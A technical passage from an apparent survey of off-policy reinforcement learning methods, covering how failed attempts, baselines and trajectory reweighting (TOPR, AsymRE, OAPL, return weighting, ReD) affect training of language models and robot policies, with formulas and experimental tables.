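Σ μ(τ) log π(τ) over successes − Σ μ(τ) log π(τ) over failures

The first sum cannot exceed zero, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, but the second sum can fall without limit. Each time the probability of a failure halves, the objective rises by 0.69 · μ(τ), whether the probability drops from 50% to 25% or from one in a billion to one in two billion. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that training can therefore raise the objective forever by driving a single recorded failure towards zero probability.

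This problem arises with old logs but not with fresh data. If the current policy assigns probability q to a failure, that failure makes up about a fraction q of new attempts, so the total push against it fades as q shrinks. In an old log, the failure's frequency is fixed, so the push doesn't fade as the failure becomes less likely under the policy.

The probability taken from failures has to go somewhere, and it may not go to the successes. Suppose each possible answer y has its own adjustable score, and the policy's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Averaged over the log, an update changes the score of y in proportion to

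μ(y) · R(y) − R̄ · π(y)

where R̄ is the log's mean reward, which is −0.98 when 1% of attempts succeed. An answer that never appears in the log has μ(y) = 0, so its score rises by 0.98π(y). A success that appears once in 1,000 attempts gains 0.001 + 0.98π(y). Any unrecorded answer that is already more likely than this success by a little over 0.001 therefore gains faster, even if it is wrong or meaningless.

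In a real language model, answers also share parameters. A failed solution usually contains a lot of correct grammar and arithmetic, and the update pushes down the probability of those too.

Le Roux and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 training problems and then trained on them once. Plain REINFORCE improved its accuracy at first, but accuracy then collapsed. By the end, most of its outputs never stated an answer in the required form. Only about a third of the stored solutions were wrong, so failures can cause this collapse even when they are in the minority.

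### The TOPR rule

Deleting the failures makes the objective bounded but loses any information they contain. Importance sampling keeps them and multiplies each update by π(τ)/μ(τ), the attempt's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. On average, this corrects for the data coming from an older policy. The ratio is a product over all the tokens in the attempt, so if each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the current policy than under the old one, the ratio is about 21,000. Capping it at 1 removes such large ratios, but a success with a very low current probability has almost no effect on the update.

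Le Roux and colleagues propose Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), which treats successes and failures differently:

1. Take a stored attempt with its reward R(τ) and the probability μ(τ) that the old policy gave it.
2. Compute its probability π(τ) under the current policy.
3. If the reward is positive, make the full update, R(τ) · ∇log π(τ).
4. If the reward is negative, multiply the update by π(τ)/μ(τ), or by 1 if the ratio is larger than 1.

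| Method | Weight on a success | Weight on a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 1 | 0 |
| Plain REINFORCE | 1 | 1 |
| Importance sampling | π/μ | π/μ |
| Truncated importance sampling | π/μ, at most 1 | π/μ, at most 1 |
| TOPR | 1 | π/μ, at most 1 |

Under TOPR, a failure that has become 100 times less likely gets 1% of its original weight. Once π(τ) is below μ(τ), the failure contributes −π(τ) to the objective, which cannot rise above zero. Le Roux and colleagues prove that this keeps the objective bounded, and that any minimum weight above zero on the failures would make it unbounded again. Successes keep their full weight, so the policy can recover a success whose probability has dropped.

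On GSM8K, TOPR's accuracy kept rising while plain REINFORCE's collapsed. TOPR also beat two established methods, PPO and DPO. PPO stops learning from an attempt once its probability has moved about 20% in the desired direction, so it made little progress on old data. DPO, which trains on pairs of right and wrong attempts, did better than PPO but stayed well below TOPR.

Training on successes alone was stable but ended with substantially lower accuracy than training on failures as well. Most of the benefit from including failures came on questions the model had rarely or never answered correctly. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, TOPR nearly doubled the base model's accuracy.

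Plain importance sampling matched TOPR in the standard set-up, where a routine limit on the size of each update hid its instability. When Le Roux and colleagues raised the share of failures to 60% and loosened that limit, bad reasoning made up 31% of the importance-sampling model's output by the end, compared with 12% for the base model. TOPR still improved on the base model under the same conditions.

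In these reasoning tests, μ was always the model being trained, as it was at the start of a training round. Le Roux and colleagues expect numerical difficulties with logs from a different policy. TOPR also needs μ(τ), which can be recorded when a language model generates the log but is missing from a log of human driving.

### The effective positive share

Many policy-gradient methods subtract a baseline c from the reward. This makes the updates less noisy without changing their average when the data is fresh, but with old data it changes the weight of successes and failures.

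For rewards of 1 and −1, a success gets the weight 1 − c, and a failure gets −1 − c, whose size is 1 + c. If a fraction p of the attempts succeed, the effective positive share, which is the successes' part of the total weight, is

p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c)) = p(1 − c) / (1 + (1 − 2p)c)

With p = 0.1 and c = −0.5, the share is 0.15/0.6 = 0.25. With p = 0.01, as in the running example, a share of 0.15 requires a baseline of c ≈ −0.89.

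| Baseline c | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure | Effective positive share at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| −0.83 | 1.83 | 0.17 | 10% |
| −0.89 | 1.89 | 0.11 | 15% |
| −0.92 | 1.92 | 0.08 | 20% |
| −0.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 50% |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 100% |

When successes are this rare, the share is very sensitive to the baseline c. Moving c from −0.92 to −1 raises the share from about 20% to 100%.

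To find the best share of successes, Le Roux and colleagues built two sets of 50,000 GSM8K attempts, one with 10% successes and one with 50%. They trained on each with TOPR and varied the baseline so that the effective share of successes ran from 1% to 100%. In both sets, accuracy was highest at an effective share of 10–20% and fell markedly above 50%. The best range was the same on MATH, which they tested with 10% successes. The effective share mattered more than the actual one, although accuracy was slightly higher when they reached the desired share by choosing the attempts instead of shifting the baseline.

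At low effective shares, TOPR did much better than truncated importance sampling. Training on the many failures lowered the probability of nearly everything in the log, including the successes, and only TOPR kept giving full weight to the updates that raised the successes' probability again. At high shares, the two methods performed almost identically.

Le Roux and colleagues offer several possible reasons why so many failures help. Failures may help balance easy and hard questions. If a model solves one question nine times out of ten and another one time out of ten, training on successes alone gives the easy question nine times the weight of the hard one. Including failures shifts weight back towards the hard question. Failures may also reduce the effect of training on answers outside the sample. Raising one answer's probability lowers all the others, and lowering one raises the others,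 so an update with both a success and a failure changes the remaining answers less.

Their most extreme test of this used several rounds of training. In each round, the model wrote 64 solutions per problem. The researchers kept only the first correct one for each problem and filled the rest of the 50,000-attempt batch with randomly chosen failures. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. The method worked less well in the early rounds on MATH, where the model rarely succeeded. It discards surplus successes, and a log like the running example has too few successes to discard any.

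### A baseline below the mean

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, AsymRE, applies the plain update to old data without ratios and controls the effect of failures only through the baseline, which is the mean reward plus a shift δV. A negative δV favours successes.

With a baseline, the change in the score of answer y becomes

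μ(y)(R(y) − c) − (R̄ − c) · π(y)

The first term is constant, and the second depends on the answer's current probability. If c is below the mean reward R̄, the second term holds back answers as they become more likely, and the policy settles at a stable mixture. If c = R̄, the second term is zero, so each score changes at a constant rate, and the answer with the largest μ(y)(R(y) − c) eventually takes all the probability, unless there is a tie. This may not be the best answer, because a common, fairly good answer can beat a rare, excellent one. If c is above R̄, the second term changes sign and favours answers that are already likely.

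Arnal and colleagues prove that, for a table of answers, training with a baseline below the mean leads to a policy at least as good as the one that produced the log. When training is repeated, with each round starting from the previous round's policy, it reaches the highest possible reward only if the baseline is below a second, lower threshold. A baseline too close to the mean can eliminate good answers early. A very low baseline avoids this but slows training.

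The running example, reduced to one choice between a good answer with a return of 100 and a bad one with a return of 10, shows how the baseline changes the policy. An extremely low baseline gives ordinary cloning, and the policy chooses the good answer 1% of the time. A baseline of 0 raises this to 9.2%, and a baseline anywhere from 10 to just under the mean return of 10.9 raises it to 100%.

When there are several good answers, a high baseline eliminates the rarest first. Suppose that correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and that one correct answer makes up 0.8% of the log, another makes up 0.2%, and the rest are failures. With a baseline of 0, the policy keeps both correct answers in the ratio 80 to 20. With a baseline of 0.002, the ratio is about 87 to 13. The rarer answer disappears once the baseline reaches about 0.004, which is less than half the mean reward of 0.01.

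Arnal and colleagues first tested the threshold on a bandit problem, a single choice among 100 actions with random rewards. The log's policy chose the most common action about 20,000 times as often as the rarest, and the mean reward was about 0.54. With a baseline just below this mean, the final policy still used many actions, but with a baseline at or above it, the policy used only one. In a test with 40 rounds of training, baselines below the mean improved the policy each round, while those at or above it left the policy stuck on a suboptimal action. Baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 led to lower final rewards than baselines of 0.5 or less.

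Arnal and colleagues then trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Each model wrote eight attempts per problem, and the copy that generated the attempts was updated only every 250 training steps. Training accuracy tended to rise as δV approached zero from below, but both training and test accuracy collapsed at zero and above. In repeated runs on Llama 8B, all seven with δV = 0 collapsed, while those with δV = −0.1 were much more stable. They suggest setting δV to about −0.1.

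### Why some failures still help

A baseline equal to the mean reward gives an effective positive share of 50% for any value of p. AsymRE is therefore stable only when the share is above 50%, while TOPR works best at 10–20%. In the set with 10% successes, the mean reward is −0.8 and TOPR's best baselines lie between about −0.38 and 0, well inside the range where AsymRE collapses.

The likely explanation is the weight each method gives to failures that have already become improbable. AsymRE keeps this weight constant, so successes must carry enough weight to keep the policy stable. In TOPR the weight shrinks as failures become less probable, much as it does with fresh data, so failures can safely make up most of the total.

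AsymRE also differs in setting a separate baseline for each problem. In the GSM8K test where plain REINFORCE collapsed, the baseline was 0 for every problem. That was below the log's overall mean reward of about 0.33, but above the mean reward on problems the model usually failed, which was negative. The high baseline on those problems may have contributed to the collapse.

"Favour successes" can also mean either giving each success more weight than each failure or giving successes more weight in total. At p = 0.01, an effective share of 15% requires each success to weigh about 17 times as much as each failure, yet the failures together still carry 85% of the weight. Both methods would give a single success more weight than a single failure in such a log, but they differ in how they divide the total weight between successes and failures.

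### The lowered baseline as pessimism

A theoretical paper from 2026 connects AsymRE to the pessimism of offline RL described earlier. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, write the baseline as the mean minus δ, with a positive δ, so their sign is the reverse of Arnal and colleagues'. The weight on an attempt is then

R − (mean − δ) = (R − mean) + δ

Lowering the baseline by δ adds the same δ to the weight of every attempt, right or wrong. This is equivalent to adding behavioural cloning of the whole log with weight δ, which keeps the policy near the recorded behaviour.

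Cao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this is the same as choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable reward model consistent with the log. If the baseline is the mean alone, their guarantee requires the log to cover every policy the learner might consider. Lowering the baseline lets the learner compete with any single policy that the log covers well.

The proof of this version depends on an added KL penalty that keeps the policy near a reference policy. The proof also assumes that each action has a predictable result, as adding a token to a text does, and that the set of allowed policies is closed under a certain kind of blending. The shift δ must shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of problems in the log.

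The guarantee weakens as good behaviour gets rarer. For every step, it contains a coverage term that can be as large as 1/p − 1, which is 99 at p = 0.01. Adding bad attempts at the same problems can increase this term, even though the number of good attempts stays the same. The count-based guarantee of Rashidinejad and colleagues hardly changes in that case.

The cloning term also makes a fixed shift risky when a log has very few successes. With rewards of 1 and −1 and p = 0.01, the mean is −0.98, and a shift of −0.1 puts the baseline at −1.08. Each failure then has a weight of −1 + 1.08 = 0.08, which is positive, so training raises its probability. Among 1,000 examples, the ten successes have a combined weight of 20.8 and the 990 failures 79.2, so about four fifths of the total weight goes to copying failures. Training lowers the probability of failures only if the shift is smaller in magnitude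 than 2p, or 0.02.

Averaging over groups of eight attempts, as Arnal and colleagues do, would not avoid this. At p = 0.01, about 92% of groups contain no success, and each failure in them would get a weight of +0.1. Their recommended shift suits models that already solve a reasonable share of problems.

### Later tests on old data

Lowering the baseline helped very little in a comparison by Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 17,000 mathematics problems, using attempts that were 64 to 79 updates old. They compared several methods with GRPO, a widely used relative of PPO that uses the mean reward of a group of attempts as its baseline, and averaged each method's scores over seven mathematics benchmarks.

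| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.0% |
| AsymRE, adapted | 47.2% |
| CISPO | 56.6% |
| MinPRO | 58.3% |

CISPO limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities but, unlike GRPO, never drops a token from the update. Lei and colleagues' MinPRO also multiplies each token's ratio by the smallest ratio among the tokens before it. This reduces the weight of any passage the current model is unlikely to reach, whether the attempt was right or wrong. With somewhat fresher data, AsymRE's lead over GRPO grew to two points (48.4% against 46.4%), but MinPRO reached 59.4%.

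Lei and colleagues tested a modified version of Arnal and colleagues' AsymRE. They set the baseline halfway between the group's mean reward and its lowest reward, instead of 0.1 below the mean, and divided the difference between each reward and the baseline by the spread of rewards in the group. In a group with both right and wrong attempts, this gives successes more than two thirds of the weight, which may be more than is useful. Even so, the gap of about 11 points suggests that the treatment of outdated passages matters more than the choice of baseline.

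A different loss function can also remove the need to favour successes. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, start from the KL-constrained solution described earlier, in which the best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Their method, OAPL, trains the policy to match that solution by minimising

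(β · ln(π(y)/μ(y)) − (R(y) − V*))²

Here β is the strength of the constraint, and V* is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(R/β) over the stored attempts at the problem.

OAPL gives every failure a definite target probability. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, with p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the target for a failure is 1/221 of its old probability. If training pushes the probability below this target, the squared error grows and the next update raises the probability again. V* is never below the mean reward, so OAPL does not use the lowered baseline that AsymRE needs. If every attempt at a problem failed, V* equals the reward of a failure and the target is the old probability. OAPL therefore learns to avoid failures only on problems where the log also contains a success.

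Ritter and colleagues report that training with OAPL remained stable even when the attempts it learned from were more than 400 updates old. On three mathematics competitions, OAPL beat a version of GRPO with importance sampling. On programming problems, it matched DeepCoder, a publicly available model trained with GRPO, while using about a third as many generated attempts.

### Failures from the current policy

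Failures can help even more when a model learns from its own fresh attempts. *AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes 2025 experiments by Zhu and colleagues (a different group from the robotics researchers above) that tested the two halves of the update separately. Reinforcing successes concentrated the model on a few familiar solutions, while penalising failures alone improved pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts is right) for both small and large k.

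Penalizing a wrong answer shifts some of its probability to the remaining answers, according to the probabilities the model already gives them. If those include good answers, the model improves without being shown a correct solution. The penalty is weaker on tokens the model predicts with high confidence, which protects basic skills such as grammar.

Learning from bad examples works by elimination, so it depends on how good the model already is. Suppose a model answers correctly 1% of the time, and training removes half of the probability of its wrong answers. If that probability is redistributed across all answers in proportion to what each has left, the chance of a correct answer rises only to about 2%. A model that starts at 50% would reach 67%. Xu and colleagues also warn that training on failures alone can be unstable and can improve single-attempt accuracy slowly. Their method, AGPO,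 adds a fixed penalty for every failure and reinforces successes mainly on problems where they are rare. On five mathematics benchmarks, they report higher accuracy than competing methods and better pass@k.

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, found that too much weight on failures can also harm performance. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 programming problems and varied the balance between successful and failed attempts. Extra weight on successes made the outputs less varied, because correct solutions resemble one another. Extra weight on failures made the models improve quickly at first, but the reward later declined, and so did the chance of solving a problem within 100 attempts.

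They traced the decline to the model's parameters. Failures differ so much from one another that most of their effects cancel, leaving mainly a shared push against text that does not look like code. In the 7-billion-parameter model, up to 90% of the total change was in the output layer, mostly along a single direction. AsymRE favours failures only if its shift is positive. Decugis and colleagues list it among the methods that favour failures, but Arnal and colleagues recommend a negative shift.

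Their method, FADE, changes the balance between successes and failures during training. It gives both equal total weight at first, then gives failures more once the variety of outputs has fallen to about half its initial level. It also concentrates on hard problems early and shifts towards medium ones as the model improves. With FADE, the 7-billion-parameter model reached its best single-attempt accuracy 20,000 steps sooner than with the best fixed weighting, and the larger model did so 2,000 steps sooner.

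## What does reweighting whole trajectories achieve?

An algorithm that stays close to the logged behaviour should do better if that behaviour is better. Reweighting improves the mix of behaviour used in training by drawing steps from high-return trajectories more often. It requires no new data and no change to the learning algorithm.

### Why new weights amount to a new behaviour policy

Give each trajectory i a weight wᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let μᵢ be the policy that produced it. Now imagine a mixed policy that picks one of the μᵢ at the start of each episode, with probability wᵢ, and follows it to the end. A large log from this mixed policy would contain every state and action in the same proportions as the weighted log. In state s, it would show action a with the frequency

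μ_w(a|s) = Σ wᵢ dᵢ(s) μᵢ(a|s) / Σ wᵢ dᵢ(s)

where dᵢ(s) is the expected number of times that μᵢ visits s. For a learner, drawing steps by weight is therefore the same as drawing them uniformly from a log with a different behaviour policy. Hong and colleagues base their paper on trajectory weighting on this equivalence. The return of the new behaviour policy is the weighted average of the old returns:

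J(μ_w) = Σ wᵢ J(μᵢ)

Suppose the weights raise the good share in the running example from p to q. A cloned table then gets an average return of 100q + 10(1 − q) instead of 10.9. Under a KL penalty, in a state that all trajectories pass through equally often, the advantage the good action needs to become as likely as the bad one falls from 4.6α to 2.2α at q = 0.1 and to zero at q = 0.5.

Reweighting cannot add actions to the log. In *Boosting Offline Reinforcement Learning via Data Rebalancing*, Yue, Kang and colleagues (2022) see this as an advantage. They describe a state where the behaviour policy takes an excellent action 20% of the time, a poor one 80% of the time and a third never. Constraining the learned policy to stay close to the original log's distribution favours the poor action. Reweighting can make the excellent action more common than the poor one, while the third action, whose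 value is unknown, stays at a frequency of zero.

### Filtering and half-sampling

The crudest method is percentage filtering, which keeps the x% of trajectories with the highest returns and deletes the rest. Keeping the top 10% of the running example leaves 100 trajectories, of which 90 are still bad, so a clone would return only 19. Keeping the top 1% would leave only the ten good ones, but the user would have to know in advance what share of the trajectories is good. That share changes from log to log, and so does the right percentage. If half of the 1,000 trajectories were good, keeping the top 10% would delete 400 good ones.

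Half-sampling fills half of each batch with good data and half with bad. In the running example, this raises the average return to 55. The method requires first dividing the log into good and bad data, which is difficult if the returns form a continuous range.

A fixed 50/50 mix of data can also be the wrong proportion. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) compares ways of fine-tuning robot policies on three tasks. On two of the tasks, an imitation method that used a 50/50 mix did worse than plain fine-tuning because the mix biased training towards states where interventions had occurred.

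### Exponential weights

Hong and colleagues instead derive the weights from an optimisation problem. Maximising the weighted return Σ wᵢGᵢ alone would put all the weight on the single best trajectory. They therefore add the entropy of the weights, which is largest when all the weights are equal:

maximise: Σ wᵢGᵢ − T · Σ wᵢ ln wᵢ

The sampling temperature T determines how much the entropy counts. At the maximum, moving a little weight from one trajectory to another gains nothing, so Gᵢ − T(ln wᵢ + 1) must be the same for every trajectory. It follows that ln wᵢ equals Gᵢ/T plus a constant. Since the weights add up to 1,

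wᵢ = exp(Gᵢ/T) / Σ exp(Gⱼ/T)

Hong and colleagues call this return weighting. They first rescale the returns so that the lowest in the log is 0 and the highest is 1, which lets them use the same temperature T for different tasks. In the running example, a good trajectory then weighs exp(1/T) times as much as a bad one.

| Temperature T | Weight of a good trajectory relative to a bad one | Good share | Average return | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
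|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 1 | 1% | 10.9 | 1,000 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7% | 16 | 737 | 4.5 |
| 0.22 | 94 | 49% | 54 | 42 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 64 | 28 | 23 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.5% | 99.6 | 10 | 38 |

The weights have the same exponential form as the KL solution for single actions, but they depend on the return of the whole trajectory. This matters when a good policy is only slightly better at each of many steps, because the KL penalty then has to be very weak. Under return weighting at T = 0.1, every step of a good trajectory gets 22,026 times the weight of a step in a bad one, even if the step's own advantage is small.

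Because of the rescaling, the weights depend on the most extreme returns in the log. If one bad trajectory had a freak return of 1,000, the good trajectories would have a scaled return of only 0.09, and at T = 0.1 that bad trajectory would receive about 96% of the draws. A large number of mediocre trajectories also reduces the good ones' share. If 490 of the 990 bad trajectories returned 70 instead of 10, the ten good ones would receive 36% of the draws at T = 0.1, and nearly all the rest would go to the mediocre ones.

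### The cost of relying on few trajectories

The effective sample size in the table is 1/Σ wᵢ², the number of equally weighted trajectories that would give an average of the same precision. At T = 0.1, a log of 1,000 trajectories is worth only about ten. Hong and colleagues express the cost with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its expected value:

P(|J(μ_w) − Σ wᵢGᵢ| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2ε² / (R² · Σ wᵢ²))

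Here R is the range of possible returns. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, but without it the right-hand side would be at least 2, which can't limit a probability.) The margin of error in the table is the ε for which the right-hand side is 5%, with R = 90. It grows from 3.9 under uniform sampling to 38 at T = 0.1.

The inequality applies only to weights chosen without looking at the returns, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. The margins therefore show how uncertainty grows as the weights become more unequal, but they are not guarantees for return weighting.

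Lower temperatures make training repeat the same few trajectories, which adds no information. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) makes the same point about successful runs of software agents. *OGPO* (2026), a method for robot policies, also uses exponential weights but caps them so that a few samples cannot dominate an update.

### Tests on mixed logs

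Hong and colleagues tested return weighting on logs from four simulated robots: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They made 32 logs by mixing data from an expert or medium policy with data from a random one, so that the better policy supplied 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of the data. On each log they trained behavioural cloning, CQL, IQL and TD3+BC for a million batches, with five random seeds. The temperature was 0.1 for IQL and TD3+BC and 0.2 for CQL.

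They also tested advantage weighting, a variant described below that accounts for lucky starting states. The two performed almost identically, probably because these robots always start in similar positions. The table gives scores for three of the algorithms on mixtures of expert and random data, averaged over the four robots.

| Algorithm | Good share | Uniform sampling | Top 10% | Advantage weighting | Uniform sampling, all expert data |
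|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1% | 9.3 | 2.5 | 13.0 | 108.5 |
| Cloning | 10% | 11.0 | 24.8 | 99.5 | 108.5 |
| CQL | 1% | 11.3 | 7.3 | 65.0 | 103.5 |
| CQL | 10% | 16.3 | 54.0 | 99.3 | 103.5 |
| TD3+BC | 1% | 13.8 | 6.5 | 37.0 | 92.8 |
| TD3+BC | 10% | 37.5 | 41.0 | 86.0 | 92.8 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that, with weighted sampling, 5–10% good data is enough for the algorithms to match their own performance on full expert logs. The averages in the table roughly support this, since the scores at 10% are 4 to 9 points below those on expert data. At 1%, weighting recovers only part of the lost performance.

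HalfCheetah shows why sampling a high share of good data may not be enough. In its 1% log, which closely resembles the running example, about 99.5% of the draws at T = 0.1 should come from expert trajectories. Yet TD3+BC scored 4, the same as with uniform sampling. With 5% expert data, it scored 59. The likely obstacle at 1% was the small number of good examples, since few of the draws were still bad. Reweighting did help CQL on the 1% log, where it scored 39, up from 25 with uniform sampling.

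Keeping the top 10% of trajectories did worse than uniform sampling when the good share was 1%, although 10% was the best setting in Hong and colleagues' search. Even when the good share was 10%, a clone of the top 10% scored 77 on HalfCheetah but only 6 on Hopper and 1 on Walker2d. The likely reason is again that random Hopper and Walker2d episodes end early, so expert trajectories make up far less than a tenth of the total and the filter keeps mostly random ones.

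Half-sampling helped slightly at every good share, but much less than exponential weights did. This is partly because half-sampling never raises the good share above 50%, whereas exponential weights at T = 0.2 raise a good share of 10% to about 94%.

On 30 ordinary D4RL logs, the weighted versions performed about as well as uniform sampling. The probability that a weighted run beat an unweighted one was around 50%, compared with over 70% on the mixed logs. Weighting therefore seems safe even when a log is not skewed, at least on tasks like these.

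The mixed logs suit return weighting in one respect. The bad data came from a random policy, so the random and expert policies' returns differed greatly, and there was little mediocre behaviour to compete with the expert's.

### Rebalancing by episode return

Yue and colleagues use a simpler rule than exponential weights. Their method, ReD, draws each step with probability proportional to

(G + b)^k

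where G is the trajectory's return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and b is a small constant that keeps the worst trajectories in use. They set k = 1, with b = 0 for most tasks and b = 0.2 for AntMaze. In the running example, b = 0 would delete all 990 bad trajectories. With b = 0.2, a good trajectory weighs six times as much as a bad one, which raises the good share only to 5.7%. Reaching one half would require k ≈ 2.6.

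On nine D4RL locomotion logs, ReD raised the average scores of CQL, IQL, TD3+BC and CRR (a method that clones actions according to their advantage) by 4 to 5 points each. Most of the gain came from the medium-replay and medium-expert logs, which mix policies of different quality. Hong and colleagues found no overall gain across 30 logs, possibly because many of those logs came from a single policy and left little to reweight. In a separate comparison using CQL, ReD averaged 79.9, compared with 77.6 for weighting each step by its own reward, 76.1 for keeping the top 10% and 75.5 for uniform sampling.

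The AntMaze results show that a log with a better behaviour policy is not always better to learn from. Only trajectories that reach the goal earn a reward there, so setting b = 0 removes every failure. This lowered IQL's average score over six mazes from 61.2 to 40.3. With b = 0.2, the average barely changed, at 61.3, but the score rose from 57.5 to 68.4 in one medium maze and fell from 42.3 to 14.6 in one large maze. Yue and colleagues suggest that without enough failures, the learner cannot tell good states from bad ones through Bellman updates. In a log with only successes, almost every recorded state leads to the goal.

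They therefore split training into two stages. The first uses uniform sampling, so the networks learn Q-values from failures as well as successes. The second freezes the final layers of the networks and fine-tunes the earlier ones with ReD. This raised the AntMaze average to 68.1 and the score in the difficult large maze to 49.2. The first stage is ordinary IQL, but it scored 32.6 in that maze, while the separate IQL run scored 42.3. Differences of about ten points in a single maze may therefore be due to chance, although the drop to 14.6 was much larger.

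### When a high return is luck

Return weighting relies on high returns reflecting good behaviour. Hong and colleagues give an example where this fails. One action always returns 0.6, and another returns 1 or 0 on a coin flip, for an average of 0.5. If the learner keeps only outcomes above 0.8, only winning flips remain. The weighted log then has an average return of 1, but a policy that copies it always flips the coin and averages 0.5.

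Exponential weights cause the same error, but more gradually. Suppose a log contains both actions equally often. At T = 0.1, the winning flips have so much weight that the coin accounts for 96% of the weighted log. The average return in the weighted log is 0.99, but a policy cloned from it would earn 0.50, compared with 0.55 for one cloned from the unweighted log. The weights favour the reliable action only when T is above about 1.2, far higher than the temperatures in the experiments. In general, exponential weights favour actions with variable returns, because a return far above the average adds more weight than one equally far below it removes.

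Learning Q-values does not solve this problem if the value updates use the same weighted draws. At T = 0.1, a winning flip has 22,026 times the weight of a losing one, so the coin's estimated value would be almost 1.

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) explain why more data does not help. They study methods that predict which action the log would contain if the episode were going to achieve a given return. In their example, a safe action always pays 1, and one of two gambles pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The log contains all three actions equally often. Among trajectories that returned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took this gamble, so a clone of those trajectories earns

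2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

The selection removes every episode in which the gamble lost. Gambling always wins in the remaining data, so no policy could have produced them in the real environment. Reweighting is therefore equivalent to changing the behaviour policy only if the weights do not depend on chance outcomes.

Hong and colleagues respond with two points. The first is advantage weighting, which addresses luck in the starting state. It replaces G in the exponential formula with

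A = G − V(s₀)

where V(s₀) is the average return from starting state s₀, estimated from the log by linear regression. Suppose that trajectories starting near a goal return 80 on average and those starting far away return 10. A return of 80 from the near start has an advantage of 0, while a return of 40 from the far start has an advantage of 30. Return weighting would favour the first trajectory, but advantage weighting favours the second. (Hong and colleagues later developed density-ratio weights, which also suit logs with very different starting states.) Subtracting V(s₀) does nothing for the coin flip, because both actions begin in the same state.

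They also ran experiments on three classic control tasks (CartPole, Acrobot and MountainCar), which they made unpredictable by replacing each action with a random one 10% of the time. CQL with either weighting still beat CQL with uniform sampling. However, many small disturbances over a long episode tend to cancel, so the return still depends a good deal on skill. The result therefore does not show that weighting is safe when a single chance event decides the return.

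Paster and colleagues' more general solution groups trajectories by behaviour and replaces each trajectory's return with its group's average. In the gambling example, a group might contain every trajectory that took the same gamble, whether it won or lost. A neural network learns the groups. Its training penalises groupings that help predict the environment's next state, because they would contain information about luck. In the table, the ordinary return-based method is Decision Transformer, and a score of 1 is the best possible expected return.

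| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | Group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four with a random element | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

CQL, trained on the unweighted log, solved the gambling task because it learned from the losses as well as the wins. Averaging requires several trajectories that show the same behaviour, which may be hard to find when only ten are good.

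### Reweighting the runs of language-model agents

A clumsy attempt at an easy task can score higher than a skilful attempt at a hard one. Logs of language-model agents often contain several attempts at the same task, which makes it easier to allow for differences in difficulty. Comparing attempts at the same task works like advantage weighting, with the task as the starting state.

*HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) uses this comparison to train a controller for a language model whose parameters stay fixed. At each step, the controller chooses one of seven operations, such as retrieving information, checking a result or submitting an answer. It learns by cloning the choices in recorded runs, with each run weighted by exp(A/β). Here A is the run's score minus the average score of all runs on the same task, and β is the temperature.

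Yi and Song tested the controller on new tasks in eight settings, with 180 runs in each. The table gives the change in average score, in percentage points, compared with the original controller.

| Setting | Weighted cloning | Plain cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | +18.2 | +8.2 |
| Database questions | +13.2 | +5.8 |
| Coding | +10.0 | −8.3 |
| Planning | +2.6 | 0.0 |
| Knowledge work | +1.4 | −0.4 |
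| Research questions | −0.3 | −4.2 |
| Long-term memory | −0.3 | −5.8 |
| Several tools | −1.3 | −6.8 |

Weighted cloning beat plain cloning in every setting, which is good evidence that the weights helped, but it improved substantially on the original controller in only three. The coding result also depends on how Yi and Song scored the runs. Scores under their original, stricter test were already close to the maximum, so they used a recalibrated one that also gives credit for testing and checking. Some of the gain may therefore reflect more checking rather than better code. Yi and Song note that the controller can reinforce useful patterns in the log but cannot directly learn strategies missing from it.

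Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, use the reward itself as the weight. They justify this with the inequality u ≥ 1 + ln u. Let u be the importance-sampling ratio π(τ)/μ(τ) for a whole conversation τ. The expected reward of the new policy is the average of R(τ) · u over the log. If rewards are never negative, this is at least the average of

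R(τ) · (1 + ln π(τ) − ln μ(τ))

Cloning trajectories with their rewards as weights maximises the average of R(τ) · ln π(τ), the only term in a lower bound on expected reward that depends on the new policy π. The bound is exact only when π is identical to the policy that produced the logs, and it loosens as the two move apart. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a related method by Qin and Springenberg, which tightens the bound by also weighting the data by a probability ratio kept between 0.2 and 1.8.

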